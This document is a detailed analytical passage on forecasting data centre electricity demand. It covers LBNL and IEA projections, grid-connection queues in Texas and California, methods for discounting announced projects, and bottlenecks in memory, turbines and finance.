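LBNL changes a few inputs at a time to see how much each one matters.

| Case | What changes | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference from reference | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 649 | – | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer AI chips of all kinds | 578 | −10.8% | 10.5% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | +2.4% | 12.1% |
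| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | −9.1% | 10.7% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and inference utilisation both 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +20.6% | 14.2% |
| All low values combined | | 521 | −19.6% | 9.5% |
| All high values combined | | 843 | +29.9% | 15.3% |

The High Inference Energy case has the largest effect of any single case because it raises the power draw of nearly every AI server. In the worked example, average power rises 28%, from 3.6 kW to 4.6 kW. Smith and colleagues report the same percentage increase for AI servers as a whole. The example assumes that a busy server draws 70% of its rated power, but the increase would also be 28% at 60% or 80%.

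Idle power affects the server's estimated power draw more than utilisation does. Raising only idle power to 30% would bring the server to 4.3 kW, while raising only inference utilisation would bring it to 4.0 kW. AI servers are idle about two thirds of the time in this model, so a small error in idle power has a large effect over a year.

The evidence for both numbers is thin. The 20% figure for idle power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed it. But other industry experts told LBNL that operators may change the power settings to make servers respond faster, and suggested that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres. If that were true of all AI servers, the total for 2030 would be roughly 900 TWh, above the top of LBNL's combined range.

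LBNL has only expert opinion on inference utilisation. Companies must own enough servers for the busiest hours, and much of that equipment sits mostly idle at other times. This is a good reason to expect low utilisation from chatbots, but a weaker one for AI agents. As the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) points out, agents can run continuously with no user waiting for an answer. A company could also schedule agents' work for quiet hours. If inference utilisation rose to 50%, the server in the example would average 4.8 kW.

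In the lifetime case, Smith and colleagues assume that shipments stay the same when servers retire a year earlier, so nobody replaces the lost machines. They argue that buyers have already taken expected lifetimes into account. If buyers were surprised by early failures and ordered replacements, electricity use would fall by less than 9%, or not at all.

The combined range of 521 to 843 TWh is also lopsided. No case has GPU shipments above IDC's forecast, and none has idle power or inference utilisation below the reference values. The top of the range therefore accounts for servers using more power than expected, but not for companies buying more GPUs than expected. The range should have covered higher purchases, since large technology companies planned to spend much more in 2026.

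### Converting to gigawatts

The reference case of 649 TWh a year implies an average draw of 74 GW (649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours). Smith and colleagues divide this by an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 148 GW of interconnection capacity. By the same calculation, the country had about 44 GW in 2024. To reach 148 GW, it would have to add 17.4 GW a year.

The conversion adds no information about how much capacity operators will request. Using the same amount of electricity would require 185 GW of capacity at 40% utilisation and 93 GW at 80%. The 92 GW difference is larger than the average draw.

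LBNL's own server assumptions suggest that 50% could be too high. The server in the worked example draws an average of 36% of its rated power, so an operator who sized a grid connection for the full rated power of such servers would use about 36% of the connection's capacity. If every operator did this, the country would need about 206 GW of interconnection capacity. To reach 50%, operators would have to size their connections on the assumption that their servers will never all draw full power at once, or keep the servers busier than the reference case assumes. The High Inference Energy case has the same equipment, so Smith and colleagues leave interconnection capacity at 148 GW, and its utilisation rises to 60%.

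### How the estimate changed after 2024

Shehabi and colleagues' report from December 2024 used an earlier version of the model. It estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Assuming 50% utilisation, the projection is equivalent to 74 to 132 GW.

The 2026 update puts electricity use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier report's projected range for that year. Smith and colleagues attribute the lower figure mainly to fewer reported GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 and to new assumptions about inference servers. The 192 TWh comes from the same model with newer inputs, so the comparison does not test the projection against meter readings.

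The new reference case for 2028 is 464 TWh, close to the middle of the old range. This doesn't necessarily confirm the earlier projection, because the inputs changed a great deal. IDC's forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half, while its revenue forecasts rose.

The electricity total can stay almost the same despite such a large cut because the amount of silicon in a chip varies. Each chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. If factories can make 100 dies, they can package them as 50 chips with two dies each or 25 chips with four. The second option halves the number of chips but hardly changes their total electricity use, because power depends mostly on the total amount of silicon.

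IDC told LBNL that it forecasts advanced GPUs in units equivalent to Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of their dies. Smith and colleagues therefore use the B300's power draw for all advanced GPUs shipped after 2026, even though later chips will draw more. Multiplying IDC's unit counts by a later chip's higher power draw would count the extra silicon twice.

Other changes happened to offset one another. The 2024 report left out custom AI chips. In the High ASIC case, 15% more of these chips adds 15 TWh, so all of them together account for about 100 TWh in 2030. IDC also raised its forecast of total server shipments in 2028 by 20%. In the other direction, LBNL shortened the assumed life of AI servers from 5.7 years to 5 and cut inference utilisation, which the earlier report had assumed was 40%. With the 2030 mix of training and inference, going from 40% to 20% lowers the average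 power of the server in the example from 4.4 kW to 3.6 kW, or 18%.

The stable total is therefore only partly a sign of reliability. The supply of dies is a physical limit that changes more slowly than chip design, so a forecast tied to it should be steadier than one tied to unit sales. But there was no physical reason for the newly counted custom chips to offset the lower utilisation. If the next revision raises utilisation again and still counts those chips, the total will rise sharply. The accuracy of die production forecasts and server power measurements is a better test of reliability than the stability of the total.

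Other forecasters' totals have been less stable. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the consultancy McKinsey published three forecasts of American data centre capacity in 2024, each higher than the last, and that published projections for 2030 differ by several hundred terawatt-hours.

### The IEA's outlook and its check for 2025

The IEA applies a similar method to the whole world. It takes past and expected server shipments from Omdia, another market research firm. It then calculates average power from maximum power, idle power and utilisation, using a formula algebraically the same as LBNL's, and multiplies the result by a PUE for each region and type of data centre.

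In the IEA's central projection, electricity use by the world's data centres rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of all electricity. AI-focused data centres, which house many servers with AI chips, more than triple their use to 465 TWh and account for at least two thirds of the growth. The IEA published nearly the same total for 2030 in April 2025 and decided a year later that it was still a balanced estimate. Investment had grown faster than expected, but shortages of memory and electrical equipment made a faster rise in electricity use less likely.

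The IEA also reports that data centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projection. Total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

This check is useful but limited, because the 2025 figure is itself an estimate, made before the large cloud companies had reported their electricity use for that year. For 2024, the IEA puts the four largest companies' combined use at 110 TWh, about a quarter of its total. Part of that is also an estimate, because the IEA derived Amazon's use from figures on water demand. The match therefore suggests that the IEA forecast one year's shipments well. An error in its assumptions about idle power or utilisation would affect both the projection and the estimate, so the two would still match.

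One year of data is also weak evidence about 2030. The central projection requires average growth of only 14% a year after 2025, which is slower than in 2025. The AI part also looks low compared with forecasts of chip supply. At the 48% capacity factor that the IEA uses for data centres in general, the projected 465 TWh would require about 110 GW of capacity, whereas the AI Futures Project forecasts 300 GW of AI compute by 2030.

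### Why LBNL and the IEA disagree about the United States

For the United States in 2030, LBNL projects 649 TWh and the IEA about 430 TWh. In the LBNL report, Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own. They attribute the difference between their result and the IEA's 2025 report to assumptions about shipments, which newer data had since changed. But the IEA updated its inputs in 2026 and still projected 426 TWh, so the age of the data can't be the whole explanation.

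| United States | IEA, 2026 | LBNL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in 2024 | 183 TWh | 192 TWh |
| Electricity use in 2025 | 224 TWh | about 234 TWh |
| Electricity use in 2030 | 426 TWh | 649 TWh |
| of which computing equipment | 345 TWh | about 477 TWh |
| PUE in 2030 | 1.23 | 1.36 |
| Capacity in 2030 | 100 GW of installed equipment and overheads | 148 GW of interconnection capacity |

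The LBNL and IEA estimates for the recent past agree to within 5%. Overheads account for a modest part of the later difference. If LBNL used the IEA's PUE of 1.23, its total would fall by about 60 TWh. The other 160 TWh or so of the difference comes from computing equipment.

Most of that is probably AI servers. In LBNL's model, a 15% cut in AI chip shipments reduces electricity use by 71 TWh, which implies that AI servers and their overheads use about 470 TWh in the United States. The IEA projects the same amount for AI-focused data centres worldwide. The categories differ a little, since some AI servers are in ordinary data centres, but not by enough to explain the discrepancy.

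AI chip shipments grow at similar rates in the IEA and LBNL forecasts. The IEA expects shipments to rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year, and the IDC figures that LBNL uses rise 18% a year from 2024. The forecasts more likely differ in the starting number of chips, how much power each chip adds and which country the chips go to.

LBNL probably overestimates how many AI chips are installed in the United States. IDC uses its worldwide figure for custom chips as its American forecast, and LBNL's reference case adopts that forecast, although Google runs some of its TPUs abroad, for example in the Netherlands and Taiwan. If a quarter of these custom chips were installed abroad, American electricity use in 2030 would be about 25 TWh lower. The IEA instead divides a world total among regions, using IDC's regional data and indicators such as data centre revenue and planned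 projects. It places 47% of the world's computing capacity in the United States in 2030. This method can miss a change in where companies install AI servers specifically.

The IEA allows for bottlenecks in its central projection, while LBNL assumes that buyers will install and switch on the servers in the shipment forecast, without modelling whether the grid can power them.

Data for 2026 should help show which projection is closer. LBNL's reference case has American data-centre electricity use growing 29% that year, to about 300 TWh. The IEA's projection implies average growth of 14% a year after 2025, which would give about 255 TWh in 2026. The 45 TWh gap is large enough to show up in companies' reported electricity use and in utilities' sales, even though neither covers every data centre.

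The capacity figures in the table each imply utilisation of about 50%, but they are not directly comparable because the IEA's figure leaves out the margins that operators add when they request a grid connection.

### Projections from BloombergNEF, EPRI and the EIA

BloombergNEF, an energy research company, also bases its forecast on chips. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that the company's base case has American data centre demand reaching about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033. That is growth of 21% a year, the same rate as in LBNL's reference case from 2026 to 2030.

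The levels are harder to compare, because BloombergNEF's 118 GW of "demand" could be average draw, peak draw or capacity. If it is average draw, annual use would be 1,034 TWh, far above LBNL's highest case. If it is capacity with 50% utilisation, annual use would be 517 TWh, just below LBNL's lowest. BloombergNEF's figure could therefore be higher or lower than LBNL's 649 TWh, depending on which measure it uses.

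EPRI's 2026 scenarios put American data centre electricity use in 2030 at roughly 390 to 800 TWh. They cover the same electricity use as LBNL's total, including cooling, but EPRI starts from planned data centres rather than equipment. LBNL's reference case is a little above the middle of EPRI's range, and the IEA's figure is near the bottom. This gives LBNL some support from a separate kind of evidence, though a range this wide would include most plausible forecasts.

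OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects servers will use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. That range excludes cooling, which the EIA counts separately. LBNL's reference case has servers using about 425 TWh in 2030, close to the low end of the EIA's range for 2050.

Much of the EIA's range comes from one assumption about efficiency. In its baseline case, the average power draw of servers falls by 10% every three years after 2040, on top of past trends. Three such reductions by 2050 would lower use by 27%. If they apply to all servers, removing them would raise the baseline from 446 TWh to about 610, closing nearly half of the gap with the high case. In the high case, there are no such additional reductions, and AI servers make up a larger share of the stock. Cooling, which the server figures exclude, also uses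 84 TWh more than in the baseline.

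## Forecasting from grid connection requests and announced projects

Shipment data can show how many servers companies will buy, but not where they will plug them in. Utilities have to plan for particular places, so they start from the requests that developers file to connect data centres to the grid. Each request gives a site, a capacity in megawatts and a start date. The total is usually far more than developers will build, so forecasters scale it down:

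expected peak load = requested capacity × chance of completion × peak use as a share of the request × share of the ramp completed

The ramp is the period, often several years, in which an operator fills a new site with equipment. A 1,000 MW request counts as 150 MW if it has a 50% chance of completion, its peak use is 60% and it is halfway through its ramp. Peak use is the highest demand a site reaches, so it is higher than the average utilisation of a grid connection, which LBNL put at 50%.

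### Why developers request more than they build

A developer who wants one campus can apply to several utilities and build wherever a connection comes first, and each utility counts the whole campus. Other applicants are speculators. According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*, a company only had to fill out an information form to join the Texas queue, and some joined without the financing or approvals to build anything.

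Developers of real projects also request more power than they use. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues), a study by the consultancy DNV and the Texas grid operator ERCOT, analysed electricity readings from 54 Texas data centres. Among those with at least four and a half years of history, the highest demand levelled off after two years at 40% to 50% of the authorised connection, on average. On a typical day, demand peaked at about 20% of the connection during the first 1,000 days, and at 30% after five and a half years.

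These readings suggest that LBNL's 50% figure is too high for older sites, since average use can't exceed the average daily peak. They are a weaker guide to new AI campuses, because only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centres and 13 were cryptocurrency mines, which often cut their use when electricity is expensive.

The median site began computing within three months of first drawing power, but a tenth of the large cloud data centres took almost three years.

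Utilities have little financial reason to challenge inflated requests. Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues point out in *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* that utilities in the American Southeast can recover the cost of new power plants from their customers, who often bear the risk of overbuilding. Growth is also good for shareholders. Walton (2026) reports in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* that the Texas utility CenterPoint expects load to grow 50% by the end of 2029. But utilities also have a duty to supply power reliably, which gives them a legitimate reason to plan for more demand than they expect.

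### Texas and its 368 GW forecast

ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas. Its queue of large loads (sites of 75 MW or more) grew from under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025 (Henry, *Large Load Update*). By June 2026 the queue had reached 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

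In April 2026, ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast that demand would reach 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record at the time of 85,508 MW. ERCOT (2026) warned that the figure was higher than it expected and was "not a prediction of what will be built". It published the forecast anyway because state rules required it to use the large loads that utilities reported.

ERCOT had faced the same problem a year earlier and had corrected for it. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) divides requests into contracts, which have a signed agreement and a financial commitment, and officer letters, in which an executive of the utility vouches for a project that has no signed agreement. ERCOT then made three adjustments based on recent projects:

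- It delayed every project by 180 days, the average delay for projects due in 2022 to 2024.
- It cut data centres to 49.8% of their requested capacity, because that was the average site's peak use.
- It cut officer-letter projects to 55.4%, the share of those due in 2024 that had started drawing power.

Both cuts apply to a data centre backed by an officer letter rather than a contract, so the forecast counts a 1,000 MW request as 276 MW and assumes it arrives six months late. A contracted data centre of the same size counts as 498 MW.

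The adjustments reduced the forecast for 2031 from 218 GW to 150 GW. S&P Global (2025) reported that Courtney Hjaltman, a member of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, tried to reproduce the result from the published percentages and got different numbers. The commission approved the adjusted forecast for one year only.

Both percentages have weaknesses. The 55.4% is a share of projects, not of megawatts, and it counts a project as a success once it draws any power. It also counts late projects as failures. ERCOT then delays the remaining projects by 180 days, so it partly counts lateness twice, which lowers the forecast. ERCOT also assumes that every contracted project will succeed, which raises the forecast. The 49.8% weights small and large sites equally. ERCOT applied all these figures to projects due as late as 2031, although Rosenberg and colleagues argue that projects with later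 start dates face more risks of delay or cancellation.

### Batch Zero instead of a track record

In May 2026, ERCOT offered the commission two ways to correct the 368 GW forecast. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes the first as a new realisation rate. To calculate it, ERCOT would count how many of the data centres that utilities had listed in 2025 as due to start by March 2026 had started by then. The notice does not give the resulting rate. The second was to use Batch Zero, a one-time study of how much of the queue the grid can serve.

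Batch Zero sorts requests into three groups. Base load consists of mature projects that keep their full requested capacity. Studied load consists of projects that may get only part of their request, depending on what the grid can carry. ERCOT excludes the rest until a later study. ERCOT recommended using Batch Zero because it would lead to a plan for building power lines, and the commission agreed on 18 June. ERCOT reports that the commission told it to use the base load figure.

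*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, gives the preliminary sorting as of 28 July. The last column below shows the average capacity per project.

| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Average size (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 430 |
| Eligible, group undecided | 49 | 25 | 510 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 900 |
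| Left out, no technical model | 47 | 20 | 430 |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 |
| Total | 688 | 498 | 720 |

In June, ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load. Six weeks later, about 205 GW was eligible, so the criteria screened out much less load than expected.

In the table, base load makes up 22% of the projects but only 13% of the capacity, because the least advanced projects tend to be the largest. A realisation rate based on the number of projects rather than megawatts would therefore overstate how much capacity developers will build.

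Unlike a historical rate, Batch Zero identifies which projects are advanced, and planners need to know this to decide where to build lines. But it measures projects' readiness rather than what happened to earlier projects, and it does not correct for oversized requests if ERCOT counts base load at its full capacity. If base load sites peak at half of what they requested, as earlier sites did, 65 GW of requests would become about 32 GW of demand. The commission could have used Batch Zero to select projects and a historical rate to discount them.

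In July, Vegas told state senators to expect demand of about 175 GW in 2032, much lower than the April forecast (Cobler 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). A heatwave had just raised the record to 91 GW, so demand would grow by 84 GW, partly because of population growth and other industries.

As a rough comparison, applying ERCOT's 2025 percentages to the July table gives an expected peak use of 70 GW, if base load counts as contracts (32 GW) and the other 139 GW of eligible capacity counts as officer letters (38 GW). The growth would be smaller because some of the base load is already running and the sites will not all peak at the same time.

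Rosenberg and colleagues expect far less demand. In their base case, data centres and cryptocurrency mines draw 14.1 GW during the Texas grid's busiest hours in 2035, up from 2.8 GW in 2025. This is probably too low, because they measured demand as a share of each site's authorised connection but applied that share to forecasts of installed capacity, which is usually smaller than the connection. Even double their result would be far below what ERCOT's queue implies.

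### The audit of Texas data centres

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to verify data centre projects before letting them advance. ERCOT paused its approvals, which held up 17 data centres and cryptocurrency mines that had finished every other step. Together they were due to reach 6,608 MW within five years.

The audit matters for the forecast because Batch Zero relied heavily on developers' own declarations. To qualify as base load, many developers only had to attest that they had ordered equipment, hired a contractor and found a customer. According to a presentation by ERCOT, the auditors can now ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules and signed contracts, and can inspect sites due to start before April 2027. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail the checks or don't respond. It plans to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026).

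ERCOT gave utilities provisional classifications on 3 September. It plans to file the audit results on 10 December, and the commission is due to discuss them on 17 December. As of early December 2026, the share of requests that will survive is therefore unknown. ERCOT also needs the final classifications to complete its adjusted forecast. For a national reliability assessment, it prepared a placeholder that combines its ordinary economic forecast with the large loads from the 2025 adjusted forecast, and so still uses the discounts that the commission chose to replace.

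ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers must submit, and only about 18% were acceptable on first review. This low rate is weak evidence about how many projects are real, because fixable paperwork errors probably explain part of it.

A better test of the queue will come in the first half of 2027. In August, ERCOT listed six large loads totalling about 2 GW that were due to start in the first quarter, and 17 totalling about 6.9 GW that could start in the second. If few of these start on time, forecasters will need to discount even the most advanced projects in the queue.

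### Tariffs that filter the queue

Other utilities make speculative requests expensive through large-load tariffs, which set prices and contract terms for very big customers. These tariffs typically include a deposit, a minimum payment and a fee for leaving early. AEP Ohio's tariff, which regulators approved in 2025, makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

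Such a tariff also discourages oversized requests. A developer that reserves 1,000 MW and peaks at 500 MW would pay for 850 MW. If it reserved 588 MW instead, it would pay only for the 500 MW it uses.

Forecasters who use historical discounts have to allow for this change, because a realisation rate is only valid for the rules under which it was measured. If a tariff has already removed speculators and made developers request only what they need, cutting the remaining requests to 49.8% would apply the same correction twice.

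A tariff does not remove every reason for inflated forecasts. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the way utilities make profits, changing state policies and public opposition to data centres complicate attempts to curb speculation.

### California's confidence levels

California publishes enough of its method for outsiders to check the result. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) starts from 23,278 MW of requests that seven utilities reported in December 2025. The commission sorts the requests by how far they have advanced and gives each group a confidence level, which is the share of capacity it expects developers to complete. It uses lower confidence levels to plan the state's power supply and higher ones to plan local lines, where a shortage is harder to fix.

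It then assumes that sites will peak at 67% of their requested capacity. This is the upper end of what Silicon Valley Power, a utility with many data centre customers, has observed. The table compares the resulting discounts with those ERCOT used in 2025.

| Stage of project | Expected completion | Peak use | Share of request counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, contract | 100% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Texas, officer letter | 55.4% | 49.8% | 27.6% |
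| California planning forecast, signed agreement | 70% | 67% | 46.9% |
| California planning forecast, active application | 33% | 67% | 22.1% |
| California planning forecast, inquiry | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| California local forecast, signed agreement | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| California local forecast, active application | 50% | 67% | 33.5% |
| California local forecast, inquiry | 10% | 67% | 6.7% |

Texas's forecast and California's planning forecast count almost the same share of signed projects' capacity. Texas assumes that all the projects will open and use half their capacity, while California assumes that fewer will open but will use more of theirs. The two states could therefore forecast the same total demand and still disagree about how many connections to build.

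The planning forecast adds 4,855 MW by 2040 to about 1,000 MW of existing demand. Multiplying the state's totals by the shares in the table gives only about 4,505 MW. The commission makes an exception for Silicon Valley Power's area, where it assigns 100% confidence to all requests because new projects quickly replace any that drop out. This exception adds the remaining 350 MW. The same method reproduces the local forecast of 7,381 MW.

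The confidence levels are judgements based on what utilities told the commission about past completions, dropouts and duplicates. California's planning forecast also depends on the peak-use figure, and would fall to about 3,600 MW with the Texas figure of 49.8%.

When a developer has no credible schedule, the commission assumes a straight-line ramp over seven years. It also assumes that projects without a signed agreement will take three to five years to start. Forecast growth levels off after the mid-2030s because the forecast includes only projects developers have already proposed. Request-based forecasts can therefore be too high for the next few years and too low for later ones.

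To illustrate the planning method, suppose a utility has requests for 14 data centres of 250 MW each. Four have signed agreements, six have active applications and four are inquiries.

- signed agreements: 1,000 MW × 67% × 70% = 469 MW
- active applications: 1,500 MW × 67% × 33% = 332 MW
- inquiries: 1,000 MW × 67% × 0% = 0 MW

The utility would expect about 800 MW of demand from 3,500 MW of requests. If the signed projects start their ramps in January 2027 and the applications in January 2030, then by the end of 2030 the signed projects will have reached four sevenths of their full demand and the applications one seventh. Expected demand will be about 315 MW at that point and will not reach the full 800 MW until the end of 2036.

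### When projects fail together

The 800 MW is an average, and the method gives no range around it. The range depends on whether projects succeed or fail independently.

If each project in the invented queue succeeds or fails independently of the others, the successes and failures will partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total capacity that opens, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is then about 250 MW. The chance that no project opens is less than one in a thousand.

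Now suppose that one shared cause, such as investors' willingness to fund AI, decides which projects open. There is a 33% chance that all ten signed and applied-for projects open and demand reaches 1,675 MW. There is a 37% chance that only the signed projects open, for 670 MW, and a 30% chance that none do. Each project has the same probability of opening as before and average demand is still 800 MW, but the standard deviation rises to about 670 MW.

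A larger queue reduces the uncertainty only to the extent that its projects are independent. With ten times as many projects of a tenth the size, the standard deviation would fall to about 80 MW if they were independent, but would stay at 670 MW if they all shared one cause. Real queues are somewhere in between, because data centres in the same region compete for the same transformers and depend on the same few AI companies. Abbott's order also showed that one political decision can delay 17 projects at once.

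Manickaraj and colleagues accounted for shared causes of growth in a Monte Carlo study, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. They estimated that data centres in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas had 4.3 GW of capacity in 2025. In each of 100,000 runs, they drew growth rates from 15 published forecasts and applied the same rates to the whole region, so high growth at one utility was never offset by low growth at another. The middle 75% of runs gave between 6.7 and 11 GW in 2031.

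The utilities' own forecasts came to about 14.3 GW. Only 218 runs exceeded this, and Manickaraj and colleagues conclude that the utilities are planning for a future with a 1-in-500 chance.

That conclusion is too strong. The highest growth rates the model can draw are 27% a year for the early period and 13.5% for the later one. The published results imply that the early rate applies for four years and the later one for the next two, so the model's maximum for 2031 is 4.3 × 1.27⁴ × 1.135² = 14.4 GW. The utilities' forecast is close to that maximum, and only runs that draw the highest rate in both periods can exceed it. The 0.2% reflects the published forecasts the model draws from, and those forecasts could all be wrong in the same direction.

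The model also assumes that the Southeast will grow at the national or global rate. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the Southeast's share of American data centre growth rose between 2024 and 2025. If its share keeps rising, the region could reach 14.3 GW without unusual national growth. Manickaraj and colleagues also had to estimate how much of the utilities' planned growth was for data centres, because some utilities do not publish this figure. The study gives good reason to question the utilities' forecasts, but not a reliable probability that they are wrong.

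### Checking announcements from above

Outsiders can often see whether a project is real. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 41 of the 407 Texas sites in a commercial database and 40 of the 244 requests in the utilities' log, using building permits, satellite images, press reports and interviews with developers. They concluded that the 40 requests they checked included most of the viable projects in the log. If so, fewer than a third of the 244 requests were viable.

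Projects in the commercial database, most of which developers had announced publicly, were much more likely to go ahead. The main uncertainty was when they would start. Projected installed capacity in Texas in 2027 ranged from 19 GW in the low case to 40 GW in the high case, mainly because of different assumptions about start dates. All the cases reached about 45 GW by 2030.

Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the world's largest AI data centres. The images show when crews clear the land, put up walls and install cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity servers use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can use. Permits add details such as the number of backup generators. But an image can't show whether the servers are running, and a developer may hold permits for phases it never builds.

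Stargate is a good test of the method because its backers first described it in dollars. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced that the venture would invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $500 billion would pay for about 13 GW. OpenAI later described the commitment as 10 GW.

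The first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was to have eight buildings and 1.2 GW of capacity, or 12% of the 10 GW promised. OpenAI was using the first part by September 2025, and the developer, Crusoe, aimed to finish the rest by mid-2026. At the end of 2025, one year into the four-year venture, OpenAI used 1.9 GW from all its suppliers, including companies outside Stargate, so Stargate was supplying it with less than a fifth of the promised capacity. The 1.9 GW figure is too old to show how much capacity operates now, but counting finished buildings in recent images would give a maximum.

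Abilene also shows that satellite images don't reveal who will use a site's capacity. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a March 2026 report that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand the campus, and that Meta was in talks to take the capacity instead. If Meta takes it, the buildings will look the same and the grid will supply the same power, but the capacity will no longer count towards Stargate. That matters to someone checking OpenAI's promise, though a grid planner can ignore it.

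Some developers plan to avoid the queue by building gas power plants at their data centres. The IEA found that only about a fifth of these onsite gas projects in the United States had begun land clearing or construction. More could still start, because many of the projects are recent. But a project that hasn't cleared its land is unlikely to supply much power in the next year or two, whatever start date the developer has announced.

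## What scenarios assume about bottlenecks, finance and policy

Chip sales, server shipments and grid requests each measure one part of the buildout. A data centre needs chips, servers and power at the same time, as well as money and permission to build, so a scenario has to combine assumptions about all of them.

The simplest way to combine bottlenecks is to assume that a data centre needs every input in a fixed proportion, so the scarcest input limits how much companies can build. Suppose that in one year memory makers can supply enough for 30 GW of new data centres, power companies enough for 32 GW, and all other suppliers enough for 40 GW. Companies can then build 30 GW. If memory makers double their output, companies can build only 32 GW, about 7% more, because power becomes the limit.

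Under the same rule, a scenario that uses the central estimate for every input will be too optimistic. If five inputs each have an independent, even chance of supporting 30 GW, the chance that all five will is 1 in 32.

Real inputs are more flexible than fixed limits imply. High prices attract new suppliers, and a developer who can't get a grid connection can sometimes buy a gas turbine. A shortage of grid connections in one state may also only move a project to another, whereas a memory shortage limits construction everywhere.

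### Bottlenecks in 2026

The clearest worldwide shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. The IEA reported in 2026 that the shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers could shorten it by building factories, but they are cautious. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, makers of scarce equipment will expand existing factories modestly and open few new ones.

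The newsletter gives lead times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. The venture capital investor David Cahn says in *AI in 2026* that AI data centres take about two years to build on average. A developer who ordered everything in December 2026 could therefore have a finished building at the end of 2028 and transformers by the end of 2029, but no turbines until the end of 2031. New turbine orders will hardly affect the capacity running in 2030, so forecasters can learn more from manufacturers' existing orders.

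Those orders rose 70% in 2025, partly because developers want gas plants at their own sites to avoid waiting for the grid. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. A 1 GW data centre would therefore take 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines from a supply that utilities also need, so avoiding the grid bottleneck worsens the turbine bottleneck. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas may power data centres by 2030. Even the low end is ambitious, since by the newsletter's count only 5.6 GW of onsite capacity is under construction, out of 70 GW proposed.

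Some warnings about power are less alarming than they look. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports a finding by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas will have no matching generation by 2030. But developers will never build most of those loads. If the percentage applies to the 438 GW in the queue in June, there could still be generation for almost 88 GW, which is more than the 84 GW of growth that ERCOT's chief executive expected by 2032.

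Evidence on skilled labour is thinner. Cahn predicted in December 2025 that shortages of skilled workers, generators and cooling units would delay many data centres in 2026. Some delays followed. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The cut is only 3%, and the late deliveries could reflect a lack of chips or power rather than workers. Cahn suggested a better test, which is whether the large cloud companies start storing new chips in warehouses because they have nowhere to install them.

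Local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that cloud companies use. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) lists community acceptance among AI companies' serious challenges. A pause in one state probably moves projects elsewhere, as long as few other states copy it. Few sites are remote enough to avoid residents' objections. The IEA counted 21 large AI data centres under construction in America, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

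### Finance as a separate assumption

A forecast based on chip supply assumes that somebody will pay for the chips. For years that was a safe assumption, because the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of their own profits. The IEA now considers the investment too large for company balance sheets alone. Five companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026. The pace of construction now depends on how much investors and lenders expect AI to earn.

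Four of those companies give regular guidance, which Fitzgerald has collected.

| Planned capital spending in 2026 ($ billion) | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

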